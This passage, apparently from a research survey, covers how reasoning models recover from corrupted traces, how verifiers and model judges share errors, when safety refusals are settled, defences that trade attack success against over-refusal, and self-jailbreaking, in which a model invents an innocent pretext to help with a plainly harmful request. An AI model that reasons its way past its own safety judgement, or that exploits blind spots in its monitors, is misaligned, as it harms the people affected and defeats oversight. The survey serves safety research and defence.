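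Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the alteration. Early alterations did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also added up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 95.0% to 88.1%. If each wrong step had independently made R1-Distill-Llama-8B lose 5% of its remaining correct answers, its accuracy after five would have been only 77%. A likely reason for the smaller drop is that wrong steps easily mislead the model on a few problems but not on most. The same kind of mixture can distort METR's curves.

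After most alterations, the models wrote phrases such as "Wait, no". A classifier labelled about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces as expressing doubt. That share jumped after these alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead reduced doubt to about half the usual level, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including the deliberate errors. Early paraphrasing also shortened four of five models' traces by about 60%. von Recum and colleagues think that paraphrasing removes the hedging and self-correction, and that the model then continues in the same confident style and checks less. If so, the brittleness to wording described in the previous section also occurs inside the reasoning trace.

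The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because paraphrasing rewrote everything before the cut, while the other alterations changed only the last step. Von Recum and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 paraphrases from each subject with the originals, and it classified 7% of those in mathematics and 8% of those in logic as not equivalent. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from content that was lost in paraphrasing.

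They also tested doubt directly by adding "Wait" after each alteration to the logic problems. When an unrelated trace had interrupted the model early on, this raised the robustness score by 20.5 points. After a wrong step, it added about one point or less, though most models had little room to improve there. Expressing doubt evidently helps a model that has gone off topic, but there is less evidence that it helps a model find a mistake in an argument that is still on topic.

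Recovery also takes more computation. A single wrong step lengthened QwQ-32B's trace by 16%, and a Wikipedia paragraph by 167%. The smallest model wrote more than seven times as much as usual after a Wikipedia paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after almost any alteration, even a correct step, so the interruption itself seems to have caused the extra work. An agent's context often includes web pages and tool outputs, and irrelevant text in them could make the agent much slower and more expensive without changing its answers.

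### Much lower recovery in other tests

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found that models often fail to recover when their reasoning is diverted. They interrupted a model's correct trace with the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different question. Across 15 open-weight models, recovery averaged 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding, on questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts. General ability did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores of the 15 but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

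*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) found the worst recovery. It tested four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, again using only problems that each model solved reliably. GPT-5 rewrote about a tenth of a correct trace to make it misleading but still fluent. The models then reached the right answer only 12% to 15% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards correct final answers to clean prompts. Such training can produce self-correction as a by-product, but it doesn't specifically teach a model when not to rely on the text in its context.

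Several of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested also appear in other studies, so it is possible to compare the same model under different kinds of damage. The table does this for the smallest of them and one of the strongest:

| Study | What the researchers planted | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | One wrong step, in logic | 63% | 99.8% |
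| Li and Goyal | A fifth of an unrelated trace, in mathematics | 61% | 80% |
| Li and Goyal | The same, in coding | 41% | 48% |
| Li and colleagues | A smooth but misleading passage, in school mathematics | 12% | Not tested |

The problems also differ, so the damage does not explain all of the variation. But school mathematics is not harder than the other tasks, and the smallest model did worst on it by a wide margin.

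The length and plausibility of the planted text probably explain much of this. A paragraph about the American Civil War is out of place in an algebra problem. A fifth of a trace in the model's own style is easier to continue, and a small model may not recognise a subtle error by GPT-5. The wrong steps in the study by von Recum and colleagues may also have been too mild. They came from an older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the one printed as an example is correct. In that problem, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number, and the supposedly wrong step restates exactly this. If many of the planted steps were like it, the high recovery rates partly reflect steps that needed no correction.

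### Models that err more after their own errors

Sinha and colleagues studied mistakes in a model's earlier answers rather than in its current reasoning. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to even until about turn 69.

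Accuracy fell over successive turns, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether this was due to the growing length of the conversation or the errors in it. They rewrote the conversation's history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a run of wrong answers another wrong answer is more likely.

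This breaks an assumption behind both formulas at the start of the section. If every error raises the chance of the next one, $e$ increases as the chain goes on.

Reasoning models did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This might be because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely continuations. It might also be because the software removed earlier reasoning traces from the conversation, and the models worked out each turn without referring back to their old answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Prompting those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

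This result need not conflict with the low recovery rates in the other studies, because the errors were in different places. Sinha and colleagues put them in earlier answers, which a reasoning model could ignore and start afresh. Li and colleagues put them inside the current trace, and a model can't easily discard reasoning it is still using. So a developer should not assume that a model unaffected by mistakes in its earlier answers is also unaffected by mistakes in its current reasoning.

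The repair rate $r$ therefore depends on the error as well as the model. A model with a 20% chance of repairing an error at each step corrects nearly 99% of errors within 20 steps. If it corrects only 13% in that many steps, the chance per step is about 0.7%. With a 1% error rate per step, a hundred-step chain would finish on track about 95% of the time at the higher repair rate and about half the time at the lower one.

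### Checking steps from outside

A *verifier* is a program or second model that checks a step, an answer or an action. If it checks every step, it can catch an error before the model builds on it. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps, and a verifier catches nine in ten of these and has the model redo them, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, and the chance that all of 100 steps are right rises from 37% to 90%. A verifier that checks only the final answer can reject a bad chain, but it doesn't identify the faulty step, so the model has to start again. Checking every step is slower and produces false alarms. A verifier that rejects 5% of sound steps would needlessly interrupt a chain of 100 about five times.

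Models have become much better at finding the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. When von Recum and colleagues tested several models on a benchmark for this task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 found the step 91% of the time on arithmetic problems, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. When the reasoning was about sorting words alphabetically, o3 found it only 64% of the time. An ordinary program sorts words without error, so it makes little sense to use a model to check the sorting.

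Running code avoids many execution errors. A few lines of Python would complete the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues perfectly. But they point out that much reasoning is too vague to turn into a program, and that a model can make mistakes in choosing and calling its tools. A dosage calculator multiplies correctly, but it will return a dangerous dose if the model enters the child's age instead of the weight. Tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes the tests. If it misread the instructions, it may repeat the mistake in both, and every test will pass.

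Formal proof checkers go further, accepting an argument only if every step follows from the rules. In a system such as Lean, the model writes its argument in a precise language and a small program checks it. An accepted proof of ten thousand steps is therefore as trustworthy as one of ten. The model still makes mistakes, but the checker rejects flawed proofs, which is much safer than letting them pass as sound. The checker cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a safety requirement, the model may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

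### Training on flawed traces

A developer can also raise the repair rate. Li and colleagues did so by training one model in two roles. As the polluter, it corrupts part of a correct trace and earns a reward if the corruption leads to a wrong answer. As the agent, it continues from the corrupted trace and earns a reward if it still gets the answer right. As the agent improves, the polluter has to find subtler corruptions.

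This hardly works on its own, because successful recoveries are too rare at first. The training method scores each attempt against others in its group, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, so if every attempt fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of recovery and eight attempts per group, all eight fail 92% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side, had it write a short repair, and then trained it to produce that repair from the corrupted passage alone.

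After this training, the four models recovered 96% to 99% of the time from corruptions written by GPT-5, which had written none of the training corruptions. With the two-player game alone, recovery reached only 34% to 44%. With repairs written by GPT-5, it reached only 53% to 67%, probably because the models had trouble learning phrasing so unlike their own. Accuracy on ordinary school mathematics also rose, by 4.5 to 11.6 points.

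The models were much less successful with their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues showed the trained models problems they had just got wrong, along with their wrong solutions, they corrected only 6% to 11%, compared with 0.2% to 4.2% before training. The planted errors were all in problems the models could solve, while many of their own errors were probably in problems they could not. So the training mainly teaches models to return to a line of reasoning they already know.

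*Seirênes* (2026) uses a similar game, in which an adversary writes misleading hints and gets a larger reward the more those hints lower the success rate. It also trains on clean problems so that the model keeps its ordinary skills. *AdvChain* applies the idea to safety reasoning that has started to drift.

### Checkers that share the model's errors

How much a second model helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the one it checks. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time. If its checker misses 10% of those answers, the share of errors that get through is

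$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%. If the checker misses 60% because it has the same blind spots, the share is $0.05 \times 0.60$, or 3%. The second checker may look equally good on a test of random errors. It fails on the particular errors that this model makes, and those are the only ones that matter here.

As with voting over paraphrases, extra checkers help only if their errors differ. If 5% of answers are wrong and each checker misses 10% of those errors, one checker leaves undetected mistakes in 0.5% of answers. A second checker cuts this to 0.05% if its misses are independent of the first's, but doesn't reduce it at all if it misses exactly the same errors.

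Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. On the leaderboard where each question had three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

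Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More worryingly, accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who wants the best available checker for a strong model will probably choose another strong model, which is relatively likely to share its mistakes.

These figures leave out the questions that only one of the models got wrong, so they are not miss rates. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm if its answer differs from the model's. It then misses an error only if it makes the same one. If it gets half of the model's failed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the model on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the model's errors. If the model's error rate is 5%, then 1.5% of all its answers are undetected mistakes.

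When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company or family. A developer who uses such a judge to measure a safety defence could therefore underestimate the attack success rate.

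A simulation in the same study shows that developers can't expect 20 models to behave like 20 independent filters. Kim and colleagues had up to 20 imaginary firms screen the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms chose independently, an applicant would have only a 0.3% chance of being rejected by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

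A stronger model can still correct a weaker one's errors very effectively. Von Recum and colleagues gave the smallest model's damaged traces to QwQ-32B, which reached the right answer 97% of the time, compared with 65% for the small model on its own. Checking is hardest for frontier models, because no stronger model exists and comparable ones tend to fail on the same questions. Developers of these models should measure how often the checker misses real errors by the model it will check, using answers that a person or program has marked. A different kind of checker, such as a program or a person with separate information, is also more likely to be independent than another language model.

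### Safety questions that no program can settle

To check something formally, a program needs a precise condition and access to every fact that the condition mentions. Some safety questions provide both, but many that sound similar do not:

| A program can check | A program cannot settle |
|---|---|
| Whether a dose is below the limit for the weight in a child's record | Whether the recorded weight is still correct |
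| Whether a command deletes files outside a permitted folder | Whether the owner still needs the files inside it |
| Whether a reply contains the name of a listed poison | Whether the reply would help someone to poison a person |
| Whether a program meets its written specification | Whether the specification covers the dangerous cases |

An outside check sometimes lacks a fact that better data can supply. For example, a validator that reads a system's current state can block a command that was safe an hour ago but no longer is. Other checks require a judgement. The same explanation of how a toxin works might be harmless in a biology lesson and dangerous in a plot to poison someone, and no proof system can derive the difference from the text. Developers then often rely on a second model's judgement, as in DeepSeek-R1's training for harmlessness. Errors that the two models share are most dangerous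 here, because a second opinion is often the only check.

Developers can still use formal checks to limit how much depends on judgement. An agent might be free to read and draft anything, while a program blocks deletions, payments and messages to strangers until a person approves them. That person is likely to share fewer of the model's errors than another model would. But if she sees only the model's summary of the planned action, she may approve it for the same mistaken reason the model proposed it.

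## Safety decisions made before the visible reasoning

*Early commitment* means that a model has largely settled whether to refuse or comply before it writes its reasoning trace, so the steps that follow rarely change the outcome. Some safety decisions seem to happen this way, and a verifier that checks every written step cannot catch a mistake the model made before writing the first one.

A model can decide at once and be right, as when someone asks a pharmacy's model for the opening hours or for an undetectable way to poison a neighbour. Early commitment does harm when the first decision is wrong and the reasoning fails to reverse it. In the terms of the previous section, the repair rate for that first error is close to zero. To tell early commitment apart from quick competence, researchers therefore need prompts that models often get wrong.

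### Reading the outcome from the first token

The idea is older than reasoning models. In 2024, Qi and colleagues called the safety training of chat models "shallow" because refusal depended heavily on the first few tokens of the answer. A model that began with an apology usually refused, but an attacker who could make it begin with "Sure, here is" often got the rest of the harmful answer. Reasoning models seemed likely to do better because they write a long trace before answering and could use it to reconsider.

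Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this on four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which look harmful. The prompts were difficult. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

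Ri and colleagues first tested how well a model's internal state predicts refusal before any reasoning appears. For this test they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts. They recorded the activations in the model's final layer at the first token of the trace, then let the model finish. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers labelled it as one. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict that label from the first token alone. They scored the probe only on prompts it had not been trained on.

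The probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. Guessing would give 0.5. The paper's results table has higher values, 0.90 to 0.97, for harmful and harmless prompts together. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76% to 88%.

A second probe, trained only on the text of the first token, tested whether that text was enough to predict the outcome. It scored between 0.50 and 0.52 for three models and 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the useful information was in the activations.

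They also measured how far apart refusals and compliances were at each point $t$ in the trace:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_W(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the average activations for refusals and compliances, and the denominator is the variance within the two groups. The separation was high at the first token, fell through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five other models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

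However, an outcome can be predictable before the model has decided it. A statistician might predict from X-rays which patients a surgeon will operate on before the surgeon has seen them. Similarly, the probe might be detecting the prompt's topic or style, which the model's reasoning will later take into account. The control on the first word does not rule this out. Ri and colleagues also found that the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, which is consistent with either a decision or a summary of the request. A stronger test would be to copy the first-token activations from a refused prompt into the run of an accepted one and check whether the model then refuses. Irpan and colleagues did this kind of experiment with users' mistaken opinions.

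### How much the rest of the trace changes

Ri and colleagues' other experiments deal more directly with the effect of reasoning. They sampled eight traces for each prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut trace. If $q_m$ is the share of refusals among the answers from cut trace $m$, then

$$\text{continuation variance} = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4q_m(1-q_m)\right]$$

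The value is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If seven of the eight are refusals, it is $4 \times 0.875 \times 0.125$, or about 0.44. Fair coin tosses would average 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

With only the first 20% of the trace, the variance was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as the traces grew longer. Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly follows a course set near the start. But an average of 0.2 could arise if every cut trace led to the less common outcome about 6% of the time, or if 23% of them left the outcome at even odds and the rest settled it completely. In the second case, reasoning could still matter a lot for a sizeable group of difficult prompts.

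Low variance also does not show that the decision stays the same. In a related test with the same cuts, the researchers made the model answer at once, without finishing its trace. If they did the same here, a model could comply every time when cut off at 20% of the trace and refuse every time at 100%, with zero variance at both points. Even the first fifth of a 1,000-token trace is 200 tokens long, which could contain a real assessment. The result is good evidence that most outcomes become stable early in the trace, but weaker evidence that they were stable before it began.

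Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority outcomes. These matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it improved one error rate and worsened the other, because a model can err by complying with harmful prompts or by refusing harmless ones. With reasoning, three models complied more often with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

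### Changes of mind that change nothing

Reasoning traces often read as though the model is weighing up a request. Ri and colleagues tested whether this apparent deliberation affects the answer. They took 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and sampled four traces for each. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. All three gave the same label for 64% of sentences and three different labels for only 1.3%.

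Whenever a trace switched between compliance and refusal, the researchers cut it just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 final answers from each version. Suppose a trace turns towards refusal and the refusal rate rises from 40% to 75%. The switch then has an effect of 35 points in the same direction as the text. If the refusal rate was 98% before and 97% after, the switch had almost no effect. Ri and colleagues call an outcome *locked* if the refusal rate before the switch is at most 5% or at least 95%.

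Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters occurred when the outcome was already locked. The test may have missed some modest effects, since with 100 answers on each side it could detect a shift from 50% only if the shift was about 14 points or more. But missed effects can't explain most of the non-significant results, because a locked outcome leaves little room for an undetected shift.

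When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answer in the direction of the text 87% to 98% of the time. So these models can use written reasoning to change a safety decision, though they seldom do. The change isn't always an improvement, since a switch towards complying with a harmful request also counts as having an effect.

### Nine defences and a shifting threshold

If reasoning rarely changes the decision, defences that add safety language to the trace may have little effect or just make the model more cautious. Ri and colleagues tested three defences that intervene while the model is answering and six that retrain it. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B.

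| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| PSR | Every 32 tokens, asks the model whether its text is harmful and resamples the passage if so | 86.9% | 6.1% |
| SafeRemind | Inserts a safety reminder when the model suddenly becomes surer of its next token | 80.8% | 11.0% |
| SafePath-ZS | Opens the trace with a sentence about putting safety first | 68.2% | 13.5% |
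| R1-ACT | Trains on traces that judge harmfulness early and stop if the request is harmful | 57.0% | 37.8% |
| SafeKey | Adds training on the sentence where a trace turns towards safety | 56.3% | 28.0% |
| STAIR | Trains on pairs of better and worse reasoning found by search | 53.8% | 45.3% |
| STAR-1 | Trains on 1,000 traces that reason from safety policies | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| RAPO | Rewards safety analysis that matches the risk of the prompt | 34.7% | 35.0% |
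| ThinkSafe | Trains on the model's own safe traces, some drawn out by a refusal-style opening | 30.9% | 44.6% |

ThinkSafe cut attack success by 56 points but raised over-refusal by almost 39. None of the nine defences lowered both rates on any of the four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly redistribute refusals and do not improve the trade-off between attack success and over-refusal.

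That conclusion is a little too strong. Attack success fell by more than over-refusal rose, which meets the minimum condition for better judgement given at the start but doesn't prove that judgement improved. Suppose Qwen3-8B gives every prompt a danger score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the distance between them fixed by the original error rates. Lowering the threshold until the model refuses 44.6% of harmless prompts would then reduce attack success to about 38%, without making the model any better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. ThinkSafe reduced it to 30.9%, so extra caution could explain about 49 points of the 56-point fall, leaving about 7 for better judgement.

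The same calculation gives a better result for RAPO on Olmo-3-7B-Think. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Increased caution alone would have left attack success at about 40%, so RAPO seems to have made this model better at recognising harmful prompts. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the training data included 300 prompts from the training portion of WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied four-fifths of the harmful test prompts.

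Safety training can make a model easier to attack. Training GPT-OSS-20B with STAR-1 raised the success rate of attacks against it from 26.5% to 71.7%, while its over-refusal rate fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. This may be because training on outside traces weakened the model's existing safety behaviour. Ri and colleagues used each defence's published settings for all four models, so tuning the settings for a particular model might give better results.

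The defences didn't make reasoning more influential either. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the three that intervene during the answer cut the number of switches with a real effect by up to 93%. Training on the model's own traces also made such switches rarer, while training on outside traces left their number roughly unchanged. Over-refusal rates rose as well, so most of the drop is unlikely to come from the model reaching the right decision sooner and having less to reconsider.

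Ri and colleagues note two limits of their study. The models are of moderate size, so much larger ones may behave differently. The tests also cover only refusal and compliance, and a model's behaviour in deception, privacy and multi-turn conversations could depend more on reasoning.

### Training the first decision

Developers can try to improve the safety decision a model makes before its visible reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called PreSafe, described in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They had noticed that several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) were much safer with written reasoning switched off. PreSafe is meant to preserve that safer judgement when reasoning is switched on.

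1. A safer model, such as the same model with reasoning switched off, answers a set of harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers record which it refuses.
2. They train a small BERT classifier to predict these refusals from the request alone.
3. The classifier assigns a refusal probability to every request in a larger set of about 8,000.
4. They attach a simple output layer to the reasoning model. It averages the model's activations over the request and predicts the same probability.
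5. Training adjusts both the added layer and the model to reduce the prediction error. The model also learns to answer harmless requests with reasoning and to refuse harmful ones without it.
6. They discard the classifier and the added layer, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

On 250 WildJailbreak prompts, attack success rates across six models fell from 51–64% to 14–25%. On StrongReject, a set of more direct harmful requests, they fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. Mathematics and science scores, measured for two models, stayed about the same or rose slightly.

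An experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model separates the effects of the method's two training signals. On StrongReject, ordinary training on refusals and answers cut attack success from 66.0% to 11.2%, and adding the early signal cut it to 5.4%. The early signal helped most on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where ordinary training reduced attack success only from 64.4% to 53.6% and adding the early signal reduced it to 18.8%.

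PreSafe's over-refusal results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues tested models on 500 everyday requests from Alpaca. The models refused 7% to 14% of them after PreSafe training, compared with 4% to 17% before. Few everyday requests look dangerous, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models handle borderline ones. Chen and colleagues also seem to have defined refusal broadly, since untrained Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of the Alpaca requests, about twice its refusal rate on Ri and colleagues' much trickier prompts. The same untrained model complied with 51.2% of WildJailbreak prompts in one study and 85.7% in the other, so neither over-refusal rates nor harmful compliance rates can be compared between the two studies.

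### Putting the safety judgement near the start of the trace

In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute compliance with harmful requests to the order in which models reason. Training on mathematics and code teaches a model to restate a problem and then solve it, and the model handles a harmful request the same way. In a test on a small set of harmful and harmless requests, reasoning models could identify the harmful ones almost perfectly, yet they still complied with most of them.

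The AltTrain method trains a model to judge whether a request is harmful after understanding it and before solving it. The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Each training trace begins with the first sentence of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, followed by a sentence from GPT-4o on whether the request is harmful and why. If it is harmful, the trace ends with a statement that no further consideration is necessary. If it is harmless, the rest of R1's reasoning and its answer follow. Ordinary fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

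Averaged over six sets of harmful requests and attacks, the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance fell from 82.2% to 14.3%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 83.5% to 4.8%. When In and colleagues removed the judgement sentence from the training traces, the 7-billion-parameter model complied 31.5% of the time, so about three-quarters of its reduction came from the rest of the training.

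They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which were written to contain alarming words. After training on 1,000 examples, five models distilled from R1 refused between 11% and 70% of them, compared with at most 2% before. Changing the number of harmless training examples had a dramatic effect on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Harmless examples | Compliance with harmful requests | Over-refusal |
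|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.4% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| 500 | 73.4% | 2.0% |

A larger dataset did better than any of these mixtures. With 3,000 examples in total, the same model complied with 10.4% of harmful requests and refused 2.4% of harmless ones. Both error rates were lower than with the standard 1,000 examples.

XSTest is fairly easy, however. Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9% of XSTest prompts but 58.1% of those in OR-Bench-Hard, one of their main sets. A model that refuses 2.4% of XSTest could still reject many harder borderline requests. AltTrain also resembles R1-ACT, the earlier defence in Ri and colleagues' test, which uses almost the same refusal wording and about as many examples as AltTrain's smaller version. R1-ACT raised over-refusal on all four of their models and attack success on three. The two defences' results may differ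 because of the models or the harder prompts, so AltTrain needs testing on both before developers can rely on it elsewhere.

### Steering the first few steps

A developer can also influence the early decision without retraining. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a defence for models that take images as well as text. After each reasoning step, a separate safety model scores the trace from −1 to 1. If the score is below zero, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and samples a new step.

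Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-4 write short corrections for unsafe traces, and looked for one that made safe steps likely while changing the model's other probabilities as little as possible. Phrases that mentioned safety worked well, but "Wait, think again" did not. This fits von Recum and colleagues' finding that inserting "Wait" helps a model return to its topic but does little to correct a wrong step.

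In one experiment, the researchers let the model propose up to 20 candidates for the next step and kept the safest. Without the phrase, even the best of 20 remained below the safety threshold, but with it, two candidates were enough. Commitment may therefore mean that a model facing an attack has almost no chance of changing course by itself but is still easy to redirect from outside.

SafeThink cut the attack success rate from 63.3% to 5.7% for one model on JailbreakV-28K, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for another on Hades, whose attacks use images. Most of the benefit came from intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps. The phrase it inserts was chosen using a validation set drawn from the same four benchmarks as the tests, so it might work less well against new types of attack.

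Ghosal and colleagues used MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, to measure how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary tasks. One model's accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%. But a diagram of a triangle is unlikely to trigger the safety model, so this result is almost no evidence of how the defence affects harmless requests that look dangerous. When they raised the threshold to 0.3, accuracy fell to 61.4%, which shows that a stricter monitor can interrupt even ordinary mathematics.

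None of the three methods therefore has over-refusal results comparable with those of Ri and colleagues:

| Method | Test of harmless use | Result after the defence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSafe | 500 everyday requests | 7–14% refused | Refusals of borderline requests |
| AltTrain, 1,000 examples | 250 harmless prompts with alarming words | 11–70% refused on models distilled from R1 | Refusals on harder borderline sets |
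| SafeThink | Mathematics problems with pictures | Accuracy almost unchanged | Refusals of any harmless request that looks dangerous |

A model's measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. An 8-billion-parameter model that In and colleagues trained with STAR-1 complied with 42% of WildJailbreak prompts and refused 21% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Ri and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, also trained with STAR-1, had a similar attack success rate, 41%, but refused 46% of the harmless prompts in their study. The models also differ, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. A fair comparison would test PreSafe, AltTrain and SafeThink on the same borderline prompts and use the same classifiers to judge the answers.

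### Better first decisions or reasoning that counts

For ordinary requests, improving the early decision looks like the better investment at present. It works even if the model makes little use of its reasoning, and PreSafe and AltTrain add little or no computation. Making later deliberation count is less certain to help, because reasoning can spoil right decisions as well as repair wrong ones. Suppose the first decision is wrong with probability $e$. Reasoning corrects a share $a$ of wrong decisions and reverses a share $b$ of right ones. It lowers the overall error rate only if

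$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

If a model's first decision is wrong 20% of the time, reasoning reduces errors overall only if it is more than four times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to overturn a right one. The required ratio rises as first decisions improve. If training reduces early errors to 5%, the ratio must exceed 19.

A good first decision does not guarantee a good answer, though. Ri and colleagues describe work by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong inclination to refuse through most of the trace, then lost it just before answering. A developer of such a model would need to keep later reasoning from undoing a first decision that was already right.

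Early safety decisions are also of little help with requests whose danger becomes clear only after several steps of inference. A chemistry question, for example, might look harmless until the model works out what the product is. PreSafe has this limitation because its signal comes from a small classifier that reads only the request. Methods such as deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, depend on later reasoning being able to overturn the model's initial judgment.

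New information can sometimes prompt a new early decision. In and colleagues tested conversations that began innocently and moved towards a harmful request over up to eight turns. The attacks succeeded in 21 of 40 conversations with the original models and in 6 of 40 after AltTrain. The models trained with AltTrain often refused at the turn where the harmful aim became visible. But an agent can learn a decisive fact from a file or a tool while it is working, with no new request to prompt another decision. Developers therefore need agents whose reasoning can reverse a decision, and they could train for this by rewarding traces in which the model corrects a wrong action after discovering a relevant fact. Ri and colleagues leave that kind of training to future work.

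## Reasoning that justifies breaking a safety rule

A model can also use its reasoning to abandon a correct safety judgement. In *self-jailbreaking*, a model recognises that a request is harmful, then invents an innocent reason to comply, with no attacker involved. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes a model that was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model noted that the request was a problem. Although the user had said nothing about security testing, it then assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, and helped.

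### Excuses and honest readings

Many requests are ambiguous, and a good model considers innocent explanations for them. If someone asks a pharmacy's model how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a toddler, they are much more likely to be a frightened parent than a poisoner, and a refusal could do serious harm. But a request for a way to poison a neighbour without a doctor noticing has no innocent reading. A model that answers the second request because the user might be writing a crime novel is relying on a fact it made up.

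When a model honestly judges an ambiguous request, it relies on the wording or on who usually sends such requests, and it takes into account the harm that a wrong guess would do. In self-jailbreaking, the model has already recognised the harm, but it justifies complying by assuming something that nothing in the request supports.

Yong and Bach avoided most borderline cases by testing only requests that were plainly harmful. They counted a case as self-jailbreaking if the answer was unsafe and the trace contained at least one sentence excusing that answer. GPT-5 labelled the traces. On 250 traces that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 93% of the self-jailbreaking cases, and 94% of its flags were correct.

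### Nine models trained to reason

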